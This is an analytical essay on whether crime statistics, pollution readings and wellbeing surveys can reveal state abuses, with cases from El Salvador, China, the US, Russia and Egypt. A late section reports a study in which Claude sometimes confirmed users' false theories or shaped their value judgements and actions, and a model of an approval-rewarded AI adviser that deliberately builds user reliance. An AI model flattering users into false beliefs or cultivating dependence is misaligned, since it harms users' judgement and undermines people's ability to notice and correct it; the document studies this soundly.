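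Both estimates use police counts of homicide, but the same study also used a household survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. In the survey, street robbery fell by 29%, while theft, car theft and assault did not change measurably. El Salvador's central bank runs the survey, so it is not fully independent, but a government faking its success would probably have shown falls in those other crimes too. A university human rights observatory that criticises the government also confirms that homicides fell, according to La Voz's *Observatorio universitario confirma disminución de homicidios en El Salvador*.

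### The killings that do not count

The official count leaves out human remains in clandestine graves, alleged gang members who die in clashes with the security forces, and violent deaths in prison, as El Salvador Now's *Criminologist challenges data on 1000 homicide free days* (2025) explains. El Salvador Info reports that the count has excluded the graves and clashes since 2019. But El Salvador Now's *Security authorities use under registration to hide homicides in El Salvador* (2022) reports that the authorities dropped gang members' deaths from the daily count five days after the state of exception began. If the second report is right, a small part of the decline that Santos and colleagues measured comes from a change of definition.

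Journalists and researchers have tried to estimate the gap.

| Period | Official count | Wider count | What the wider count uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | 288 | Giles's estimate |
| January to September 2024 | 93 | 100 | An internal police report |
| March to May 2025 | 20 | 58 | Official count plus 38 deaths that the authorities had not explained |

The first row comes from Giles (2024), *The Problem With El Salvador's Crime Numbers*, the second from El Salvador Now (2024), *September closes with six homicides*, and the third from El Salvador Now (2025), *Organizations report 38 violent deaths not officially registered in El Salvador*. Some of the 38 unexplained deaths may not have been homicides. Even if Giles is right, the murder rate in 2023 was 4.5, a quarter of the rate two years earlier. The omissions therefore exaggerate the fall but account for only a small part of it.

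These exclusions matter mainly because they conceal deaths for which the state may be responsible, which make up two of the three categories. In El Salvador Now's *Lack of records for deaths caused by police and military questioned* (2025), an expert argues that the missing register also prevents investigations and prosecutions of police and soldiers. Villatoro said that the 61 murders of 2026 had ended in "zero impunity", but his claim covers only the killings he counted.

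The government's favourite statistic, the number of days without a homicide, has the same flaw, because a day on which police shoot a suspect dead can still be counted. Police reported 286 such days in 2026 up to 1 December, according to Diario La Página's *El Salvador mantiene la tendencia de jornadas con cero homicidios durante 2026* (2026), although the monthly figures in the same article add up to 284.

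### The people in the cells

Since March 2022, El Salvador has arrested about 93,000 people under the state of exception, about 1.5% of the population. In October 2026 the attorney general reported just over 10,500 convictions and 244 acquittals, so almost 90% of those arrested were still waiting for a verdict. These figures come from La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*, which adds that Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 people, whom his officials call a "margin of error". The legal aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario thinks a third of the detainees are innocent.

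Counts of deaths in custody differ. According to CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026), the human rights organisation Cristosal told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in October that it had documented at least 454. Socorro Jurídico had counted 584 by early November, according to Diario Co Latino's *Ingrid Escobar denuncia "deriva autoritaria" y aumento a 584 muertes en cárceles* (2026). Some people in any prison population this large would die of illness each year, so not all of these deaths were killings. But Cristosal found signs of violence in 87 cases, and says that 78% of the dead had no links to gangs.

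If those 87 were homicides, detainees have been killed at a rate of at least 20 per 100,000 a year. That is higher than the national murder rate in 2021 and about fifteen times the official rate for 2025. Adding them to the national count would raise the 2025 rate only from 1.3 to about 1.6.

*Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (Mateos, 2026) reports that Amnesty International concluded in July that the state had committed crimes against humanity. A group of UN experts reached the same conclusion. According to CR Hoy, the director of Socorro Jurídico told the news agency AFP that guards beat new prisoners on arrival, and also described rape and the denial of food, water and medical care. The government sent nobody to the Inter-American Commission's hearing in October.

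Bukele has answered his critics elsewhere. Human rights groups evidently do not think that "not being killed, raped, or assaulted" is a human right, he said in remarks quoted in El Salvador in English's *El Salvador achieves record low homicides* (2025), or they would be praising him. He has a point. On the larger estimate by Santos and colleagues, the crackdown prevented about eight times as many deaths each year as even Socorro Jurídico's count of people who died in custody. Many Salvadorans clearly agree with him. Semafor's *Drastic drop in murders caused the popularity of El Salvador's president* called him "exceedingly popular" in January 2024, and voters re-elected him that year. (Approval ratings have problems of their own under a government people fear, and pollsters do not reach prisoners.)

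But the defence is about whether the exchange was worth making, and the murder rate does not show that there was an exchange, because a country that had reached 1.3 through good schools and fair trials would publish the same number. The fall in murder also does not prove that the state had to hold tens of thousands of people without trial. Santos and colleagues attribute only half of the reduction to detentions and say that their results are not an endorsement of the model.

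### Surveys, hospitals and mortuaries

Outsiders can check police figures against data the police do not produce. The most useful source is a *victimisation survey*, which asks a sample of people what crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told anyone. It avoids the reporting, recording and classification steps. ONS considers its survey the better guide to long-term trends in theft and most violence, and police data the better guide to homicide, robbery and weapons offences. Surveys have become harder to run, though. The response rate in England and Wales was 48% in the year to March 2026, although ONS found that the low rate had little effect on the quality of its estimates. Most American police departments do not regularly survey citizens even about their satisfaction, according to *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015).

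A victimisation survey would reveal that a police force was ignoring burglaries, but it is a poor way to find violence by the state. It misses prisoners and the dead. A man beaten by the police may not think of the beating as a crime, or may be afraid to mention it to a government interviewer. None of the offences that Santos and colleagues took from the Salvadoran survey would cover an arrest without cause.

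Hospital records depend less on what the victim calls the event, because doctors treat a broken jaw regardless of who broke it. They could reveal police violence on the streets, especially if staff note how each injury happened. They are much weaker evidence of violence in prisons, where the guards who injure a prisoner can also decide whether he sees a doctor.

Mortuary records are the best of the three for killings by the state, since a pathologist can identify a gunshot wound without knowing who fired. In 2021 El Salvador's forensic institute counted 6% more homicides than the police, mainly because the police left out skeletal remains, according to La Prensa Gráfica's *Medicina legal reportó más homicidios que la Policía durante 2021* (2022). But mortuary records only help if the body reaches the mortuary and the pathologist is free to record the cause of death. Estimates of excess deaths,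 covered in a later section, need only the number of deaths. A prisoner who is alive and has never seen a doctor will not appear in the survey, the hospital's files or the mortuary's.

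## Do clean air and low emissions say anything about rights?

A crime usually enters the statistics only if somebody reports it. Pollution needs no witness, because anyone with the right instrument can measure it, and satellites can do so without the government's permission. That makes it one of the hardest indicators to falsify for long. Local governments have distorted it anyway, and the best evidence concerns particles in the air of Chinese and American cities. (Total greenhouse gas emissions are further removed from any sensor, since governments calculate them mostly from records of the fuel people burn.)

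### Too many days just under the limit

In the 2000s, major Chinese cities scored each day's air pollution from 0 to 500. A day that scored less than 100 was officially a "blue-sky day". From 2006 to 2010, a city got full marks for air quality in a national assessment if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days, and such results affected mayors' chances of promotion. The cities measured the air themselves. Beijing's official count of blue-sky days rose from 100 in 1998 to 286 in 2010. Dialogue Earth attributes this improvement to irregularities in monitoring and reporting.

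Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained the confidential daily readings behind the scores for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They concentrated on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about three-quarters of the days that missed the limit. A city can shut factories to get more days under the limit. But wind and weather also affect the air, so no city can control it precisely enough to make days just under the limit common and days just over it rare. Their test compares how often readings fall just below the limit (*f*₋) and just above it (*f*₊):

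θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋

If a city reports its readings honestly, θ should be near zero. If it reported 40 days in a narrow band below the limit and 10 in an equally narrow band above it, θ would be about −1.4.

In 61 cities, slightly more than half, the drop at the limit was too steep to attribute to chance. If every city had reported honestly, the test would have wrongly flagged only five or six. Ghanem and Zhang found no such drop for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day counted as a blue-sky day. Suspicious readings were more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when residents looking outside would have had no reason to doubt them. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang later estimated in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (2020) that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days it reported each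 year.

The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because its readings would have no sudden drop at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang thought this unlikely, but under-reporting turned out to extend well beyond the days near the limit.

### When the readings went straight to Beijing

As part of its "war on pollution", China's central government connected cities' monitors to a network that sends it every reading in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact day each city switched over. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, even though the instruments that measured it stayed the same. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine individually, 33 had a statistically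 clear jump. The jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

Satellite data helped to rule out the possibility that the air had actually got worse on those days. Greenstone and colleagues found no jump in NASA's satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles in the air block, or in readings from monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities. In the yearly data, reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013 while the satellite measure trended downwards. Anyone relying on the official figures would have concluded that the air was getting dirtier when it was probably getting cleaner.

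The false readings affected how people protected themselves. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled straight after the switch, though an increase in news about pollution at the time may explain part of the rise. Greenstone and colleagues cite an estimate which implies that a permanent increase of 35 micrograms shortens the average life in China by 2.24 years.

Local officials kept cheating after the monitors were automated. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other business to whichever firm ran their monitors. The chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase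 came only from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted again.

After a city signed one of these contracts, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not change. Factories within 15 kilometres of a station also received air pollution penalties less often. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities where it occurred.

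Like night lights, these satellite readings are an independent measure, though not every pollution map made from satellite data is. Fisman and colleagues avoided one detailed dataset because its makers had blended in readings from the ground monitors, including any false ones. Satellites are also imprecise. The one used in the American study described next passes over each place once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and gives one value for the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide. That is enough to find a persistent bias across hundreds of stations, but not to prove that a city falsified its readings on a particular day.

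### Accurate readings on the wrong days

An average of accurate readings can still be wrong if polluters know when the monitor will be running. In the United States, measuring particles at a site every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the monitoring dates in advance.

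Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure particle levels on the other five days. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's particle level had been above the annual legal standard the month before, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

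Two comparisons make an innocent explanation unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. At 490 sites that closed, the gap then disappeared, mainly because the air got dirtier on the days they would have monitored.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. The extra warnings make up only about 100 of 6,232, so they can't explain the whole gap. Some places may also have switched monitors off at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

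So elections and a free press did not stop officials from gaming the measure, although the American distortion was far smaller than the Chinese one. In both countries, researchers could detect it from satellite data without officials admitting to it. If a government reports a large fall in pollution over many years and foreign satellites confirm it, the fall is very probably real, but the policies behind it may still have seriously harmed some of the people who breathe the cleaner air.

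### The winter without coal

In 2013 China's government promised to cut the concentration of fine particles in Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei by 25% from its 2012 level by the end of 2017. Much of the pollution came from cheap coal that rural families burned to keep warm. As the deadline approached, the environment ministry ordered 28 northern cities to move more than 3 million households to gas or electric heating by 31 October 2017.

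Local officials removed coal stoves faster than they supplied gas. In one Hebei village of 300 households, they ordered farmers to dismantle their coal furnaces before anyone had laid gas pipes, and nearly half the homes went without heating for weeks while temperatures fell to −6°C, according to Caixin Global's *Drive for Clean Air Creates 'Chaos,' Leaves Thousands Shivering* (2017). The province had planned for 1.8 million conversions and overlooked about 700,000 families. The price of liquefied gas in northern China nearly doubled in three months. Thousands of families secretly burned branches and coal and left their new gas stoves unused. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that even a hospital in Hebei struggled to heat its building.

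The authorities enforced the coal ban against people who had no alternative. Sixth Tone's *China Reverses Coal Ban for Still-Unheated Properties* reported that new gas radiators in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, stayed cold until mid-November. Police there detained a man for selling coal and warned four villagers who had burned it outdoors to keep warm.

Meanwhile the air improved. The study *Natural gas shortages during the "coal-to-gas" transition in China* estimates that, after adjusting for the weather, pollution controls reduced fine particles in the 28 cities by about 14% compared with the previous winter. Restrictions on household coal and other scattered burning produced about 60% of the total reduction. China Daily's *Change in the air* reports that Beijing averaged 58 micrograms per cubic metre in 2017, just within its target of 60.

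Some of the pollution moved elsewhere. *Natural gas shortage jeopardized China's clean air goals*, from the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, explains that the gas shortage drove users in southern China to dirtier fuels and the air there got worse. The researchers found the increase with satellites and ground monitors, so anyone with national data could see it, but air monitors could not detect that people's bedrooms were cold.

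### How a cold house improves the figures

Officials had targets for particles in the air and for the number of homes converted, neither of which measured whether a home was warm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, warmth would be an omitted attribute. Neglecting it saved the officials time, because removing a stove is much quicker than building a pipeline.

An emissions target can even reward the failure. Suppose 100 homes each emit one unit of carbon dioxide from coal, and gas would halve that. If all 100 switch, emissions fall from 100 to 50. If 30 of them get no gas, or can't afford it, and simply go cold, emissions fall to 35. The second result looks like a more successful policy. (In Hebei the secret fires would have reduced this effect, since branches and coal are dirtier than gas.)

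Other abuses can reduce emissions in the same way. A government that imprisons people stops them from driving, and one that impoverishes a region reduces how much fuel its residents burn. Low emissions are no less likely under such a government, so they provide almost no evidence about rights.

The campaign's defenders can point to large benefits. China Daily cites an estimate that cleaner air since 2013 has added 5.3 years to life expectancy in Shijiazhuang, Hebei's capital. The switch from coal also didn't have to leave people cold. Beijing's programme subsidised electric heat pumps and the power to run them, and the field study *How Do Household Energy Transitions Work?* found that it lowered residents' blood pressure, partly by making their homes warmer. Pachauri notes in *Varying impacts of China’s coal ban* that comfort and wellbeing improved by different amounts in rich and poor districts.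 But an air monitor gives the same good reading for a village with heat pumps as for one with dismantled stoves if both stop burning coal.

### What would have revealed the cold

Officials could have calculated the number of unheated homes in each village by subtracting the number of working gas or electric heaters from the number of stoves removed. They could have used gas meter readings to identify families who had a connection but could not afford to use it. *An evaluation of air quality, home heating, and well-being* (Barrington-Leigh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2019) compared villages inside and outside Beijing's programme on energy spending, wellbeing and conditions inside the home. The same survey in Hebei in November 2017 would have shown the harm while the outdoor air was improving.

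The news came out through complaints and photographs instead. By 22 November, the South China Morning Post's *Pollution fight cold comfort for families without heating in northern China* (2017) had described families with neither coal nor reliable gas. Chinese state media then published pictures of primary school pupils in Hebei's Quyang county having lessons outdoors because it was warmer in the sun than in their classrooms. The pictures caused an outcry. On 4 December, the environment ministry sent an "extra urgent" notice that let households without working replacements burn coal again, as Radio Free Asia's *China's Fuel Fiasco Leaves Citizens in The Cold* recounts. The notice came too late for some families, because workers had already destroyed their boilers.

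The compulsory ban did not cover Quyang. Sixth Tone reports that many local governments outside the 28 cities voluntarily adopted similar restrictions because clean air had become a way to succeed politically. An inspector who checked only places with an official target would have missed the school.

The public found out within weeks and the government gave way, so this was not a quiet catastrophe. A slower version followed as the subsidies that made gas affordable shrank. By January 2026, some villagers in Hebei were keeping their homes at 13 or 14°C, well below the 18°C that the World Health Organization considers safe. The Standard's *Villagers shiver in China's north as government gas subsidies shrink* reported that one family's heating bill for the winter came to more than a third of the average rural salary. A 72-year-old farmer said he used to heat his house all winter with 500 yuan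 of coal. Semafor's *China’s rural dwellers struggle to afford heating* (2026) reported that Beijing's air was good or moderate on 95% of days in 2025, up from 55% in 2013.

The press gave a less reliable warning this time. Chinese outlets covered the cold homes and the subject trended on social media, but Arab News reported that an article in the state-run *Farmers' Daily* disappeared soon after publication, as did the copies on other sites. A villager who complained about the cost asked the reporters not to name him, for fear of "trouble". In October 2026 the business news outlet Yicai reported that some cities in Hebei planned to keep paying subsidies through the coming winter but had not finalized the policy. The first gas boilers have reached the end of their eight-year design life, and most areas have not decided who will pay to replace them.

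## Would wellbeing surveys show that people are being wronged?

Wellbeing surveys have an advantage over crime rates, GDP and pollution readings because people can take account of things that no ministry thought to measure. Someone can tell an interviewer that their bedroom is cold, for example, which an air monitor cannot detect. Respondents also decide for themselves how much freedom should count, so nobody has to set its weight in a national index.

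The psychologist Hadley Cantril devised the best-known wellbeing question in the 1960s, and the polling company Gallup now asks it of about 1,000 people a year in most countries. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they are on. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by their average answer over three years. Other surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or how happy or anxious they felt yesterday.

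Answers to wellbeing surveys can change with the questions that come before them. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton 2012) found that Americans rated their lives lower if the interviewer had just asked them about politics. The drop was much larger than the one at the worst point of the 2008 crisis. So whoever writes the questionnaire can move the average by much more than 0.05 points, which is how far it would fall if a government secretly detained 1% of the population.

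Even when interviewers reach the people a government has wronged, they may rate their wellbeing highly. They may be afraid to complain, they may have stopped hoping for anything better, or somebody may have convinced them that nothing is wrong.

### Afraid to answer

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misstating what you want because of pressure from others. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must openly oppose the government before that person will too. Suppose ten people have these thresholds, in per cent:

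0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person, 10% of the population, protests alone. Now suppose a bad week lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10. They join, which brings the total to 20%, enough for the third person to join, and so on until 90% are protesting. A pollster who asked everyone about the government the day before would have found 10% opposed in either case.

Kuran cites a survey in which East Germans were asked, after their revolution, whether they had expected it a year before it happened. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. They had been hiding their views from one another as well as from the state.

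Fear affects some questions more than others. Afrobarometer, which surveys people in more than 30 African countries, ends its interviews by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Interviewers introduce themselves as independent at the start, but in the round that began in 2011, 56% of respondents thought the government had sent them. In *The Autocratic Trust Bias*, Tannenberg (2017) compared these respondents' answers with those of people who believed the survey was independent. In Guinea, 56% of the suspicious group said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of the others. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the gap was four percentage points.

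Across more than 80,000 respondents, Tannenberg found this bias in autocracies on questions about the state, but not on a question about trust in neighbours. Life satisfaction may be more like trust in neighbours, since saying you are unhappy is not usually a political statement. People may even exaggerate their hardship to an interviewer they think comes from an aid organisation. But if a government run by AI publishes its satisfaction figures as proof of success, a low score becomes a complaint about the government, and people who fear the government will have a reason not to give one.

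### How a list experiment works

A *list experiment* lets people answer a dangerous question without revealing their own view. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran one in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). They divided about 1,600 people at random into two groups. Interviewers showed each person in the first group the names of three politicians and asked how many he or she supported, but not which ones. The second group got the same question with Vladimir Putin added to the list.

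Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should support the first three politicians equally on average, and any difference must come from Putin. In January the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92, a difference of 0.81, which implies that 81% of Russians supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did.

Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed which people on the list they support, but someone who answers "four" has revealed that they support everyone on it, and "none" reveals that they support no one. Researchers therefore try to choose names so that few people will support all of them or none of them.

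This protection makes the estimate much less precise. The margin of error was about two percentage points for the direct question and about ten for the list. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from ten points to one would take 100 times as many people, or about 160,000. A list experiment can therefore show that fear is widespread, but it can't detect a wrong done to 1% of the population.

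### Do the lists find dissent that isn't there?

In 2015, Putin's popularity seemed mostly real. When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their experiment between 2020 and 2022 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023), the lists put his support as much as 23 points below the direct answers. That seemed to show that Russians had become much more afraid. But the team also tested for *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount the items in a longer list. They replaced Putin with Fidel Castro in some lists, assuming that Russians have no reason to lie about a former Cuban leader.

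| Survey | Putin, asked directly | Putin, by list | Castro, asked directly | Castro, by list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 54% | 40% |

In March 2021 the gap was about as large for Castro as for Putin. Unless Russians were equally afraid to admit disliking either man, most of Putin's gap came from the method. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was seven points larger than Castro's, which is within the margin of error. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, although they can't rule out some falsification.

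The researchers also measured support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny just after his arrest in 2021. They found that about a fifth of Russians supported him, whether they asked directly or used a list. If lists underestimate support for everyone, more Russians supported him than would say so.

In China, direct surveys regularly find that about 90% of people trust the central government. The political scientist Wenfang Tang used a list experiment in face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013 and got a figure only four points lower. Later online studies found more people misreporting their views. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) reported gaps of 16 to 22 points between direct and list answers on four measures of support for the regime. In the version published in 2019, the gap for confidence in the national government was 25 points. *Making the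 List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people shortly after China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018.

| Question in China | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019 version) | about 91% | 66% |
| Trust in the central government (Nicholson and Huang) | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Trust in local government (Nicholson and Huang) | 72.3% | 67.0% |
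| Support for abolishing the term limit (Nicholson and Huang) | 59.6% | 37.0% |

Hickel's *Support for government in China* defends the high figures. The list estimates he collects run from about 62% to 77% for the national leadership, with support for Xi Jinping at 65 to 70% in 2020 experiments. Even these are well above the 33% of Americans and 39% of Danes who say they trust their governments when asked directly. He also argues that the lists may introduce more error than they remove. Studies using other methods found less fear. In a test of how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words, Chinese respondents were about as trusting as in their stated answers. In another experiment, people told that the Communist Party had sponsored the survey did not report higher trust.

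The sponsorship result is weaker than it looks, because respondents who assume that the party sees every survey will be equally careful in both groups. Hickel is right that the Russian placebo tests cast doubt on the size of the Chinese gaps, but the gaps are probably not all deflation. Nicholson and Huang used the same control list for both levels of government and found a gap of 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 for the local one. If the extra item alone had caused the undercounting, the two gaps should have been about equal.

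Nicholson and Huang also found that people who reported high life satisfaction exaggerated their trust in both levels of government, whereas those who reported low satisfaction did not exaggerate their trust in local government. They expected something like this, because comfortable people have more to lose. But the same cautious people may be inflating both answers, in which case the reported satisfaction is partly false too. The data can't separate the two explanations.

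### Learning to want less

People who falsify their preferences still know that they are unhappy. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a process that removes the unhappiness itself. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour. Elster calls wants like the fox's *adaptive preferences*, because they unintentionally shift to fit what a person can get. He distinguishes them from the wants of a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to need little, and of someone who has tried both town and country and prefers the country. All three people may report the same satisfaction. Elster's test is whether the person was free to do otherwise, which a satisfaction score doesn't measure.

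In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, found that 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were a notably deprived group. The economist Amartya Sen, who reports these figures in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), concluded that people come to terms with long deprivation, so a measure based on how they feel will understate it.

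Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men moved on to better-paid work there, but Jayamma did not complain, because she saw this as simply how things were. Nussbaum therefore proposes judging a society by what its people are able to do and be, using a list that includes bodily safety, political participation and control over one's surroundings.

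People do not always adapt fully to misfortune. In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the accident victims at 2.96 and a comparison group at 3.82. The victims were clearly less happy, although many people remember the study as proof that we get used to anything. Later research followed individuals for years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people recover about 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they lose when they become disabled. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, found that Germans who fell into poverty and stayed there did not adapt at all.

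So adaptation makes harm harder for a survey to detect, but not impossible. If secret detainees could still answer and regained half the wellbeing they had lost, the national average would be down by 0.025 instead of 0.05. But these studies can only measure adaptation in people who remember something better. Someone born after the last free election has no earlier score to compare with, and after a permanent loss of political power, most people would eventually be in that position.

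Critics object that this reasoning lets experts overrule anyone who says they are content. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They disliked parts of the practice, valued others and knew what they would lose by defying it. Narayan argues that outsiders who dismiss such choices as products of conditioning miss the bargaining that goes into them. Nussbaum answers that governments should secure people's options and let them decide whether to use them, so a woman who can safely go unveiled may still wear the veil.

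The objection becomes more serious if the expert is a governing AI system. If it is allowed to discount contentment as adaptation, it could also discount complaints as confusion or nostalgia. It seems safer to treat adaptation as a reason to investigate a high score, but never as a reason to replace people's answers with someone else's estimate of what they ought to feel. An investigator can offer people a real alternative and see whether they take it.

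### When people take advice from the system they are rating

In a society run by AI, many people would probably get news, explanations and personal advice from the same kinds of systems that govern them. That could change what they believe about their lives before they answer a wellbeing survey.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. A single conversation seldom shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.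 One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, typically because Claude confirmed a theory it should have questioned. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements, such as telling users that a partner was toxic, and 1 in 6,000 for actions, such as writing complete messages for a user to send to a lover. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

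In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions more often than average. When the text contained signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the kind of harm. Users who had sent messages Claude wrote and later regretted it ("it wasn't me") gave lower ratings than average, but users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases appeared to act on them, still gave higher ratings than average.

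The study used thumbs-up ratings rather than life-satisfaction scores, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. It also could not follow anyone long enough to see whether they changed their minds. Sharma and colleagues stress that users usually asked for this kind of help and met little manipulation. Even so, the difference between the two groups matters for surveys, because people rated the AI lower when they could see that something had gone wrong, but not when the harm was to their ability to see it. People whom an AI system had misled about their government might likewise not give lower ratings in a survey.

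The study also found that such conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, though the cause is unclear. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, presents a model in which reliance grows because the adviser gains from it. The fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round to the next:

ε next = (1 − δ) × ε now + η × (1 − ε now)

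Here η is how much the adviser's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, someone who starts by following 10% of the advice follows about 19% after one round, and reliance eventually levels off at 83%. Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round will build up reliance if it is patient enough, because reliance today makes approval easier to get later. In his worked example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A short trial could therefore be misleading about a long deployment. The model covers only how far people follow advice, not changes in what they want. An adviser that also changed people's wants could raise satisfaction without improving anyone's life.

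### What the surveys caught before the Arab Spring

Satisfaction surveys have sometimes detected trouble that economic figures missed. Egypt's GDP per person rose every year from 2005 to 2010, while the share of Egyptians whom Gallup classed as "thriving" fell from 29% to 11%. To count as thriving, people must put their present life at 7 or higher on the ladder and expect to be at 8 or higher in five years. In Tunisia the share fell from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010, also while GDP grew. Gallup published the figures in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Wellbeing Plummets Despite GDP Gains* in February 2011, after Tunisia's president had fled and days before Egypt's left office.

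Both countries were police states, so fear does not always keep people from telling a pollster that life is getting worse. In democracies too, survey answers contain information that economic statistics lack. George Ward's *Happiness and Voting* (2020) found that life satisfaction accounts for more of the variation in European governments' election results than the standard economic indicators do.

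But the fall in Egypt and Tunisia reflected widespread disappointment, which an average can pick up. *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018) linked low satisfaction in the region before the uprisings to living standards, poor job prospects and the need for connections to get ahead. Egypt's police had tortured detainees for decades, including when 29% of Egyptians were classed as thriving. A falling score is also a poor predictor of what will happen next. India's average on the ladder fell from above 5 in 2006 to below 4 in 2019, during rapid growth, and no revolution followed.

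A sharp fall in satisfaction is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, and governments should investigate it. High and steady satisfaction is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the people answering rely on the government's AI to understand the world.

### Questions that would tell more

Asking people to rate their freedom does not solve the problem. Gallup also asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. In the 2021 *World Happiness Report*, Uzbekistan had the highest share of satisfied people, at 97%, just ahead of Norway. Uzbekistan had relaxed some controls after its long-time dictator died in 2016, so the answers may have been sincere, but the country still had no legal opposition parties.

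Questions about events leave less room for adaptation, because people can report what happened without judging whether it was bad. The most useful question might be whether the respondent knows anyone who has disappeared or been locked up by the state without trial. Suppose the government secretly detains 1% of the population at random, and each person knows 200 others. The chance of knowing none of the detainees is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 870 would know at least one. Even if nine out of ten were too frightened to say so, 87 would still report it, whereas the fall of 0.05 in average satisfaction would be too small to distinguish from noise. The question also covers people whom interviewers cannot reach.

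Asking people whether they know a detainee works less well when the victims come from an isolated group. If all the detainees belonged to a minority of 2% who knew hardly anyone else, only about 20 people in the sample would know one, and perhaps two of them would admit it. Interviewers would need to survey the minority separately.

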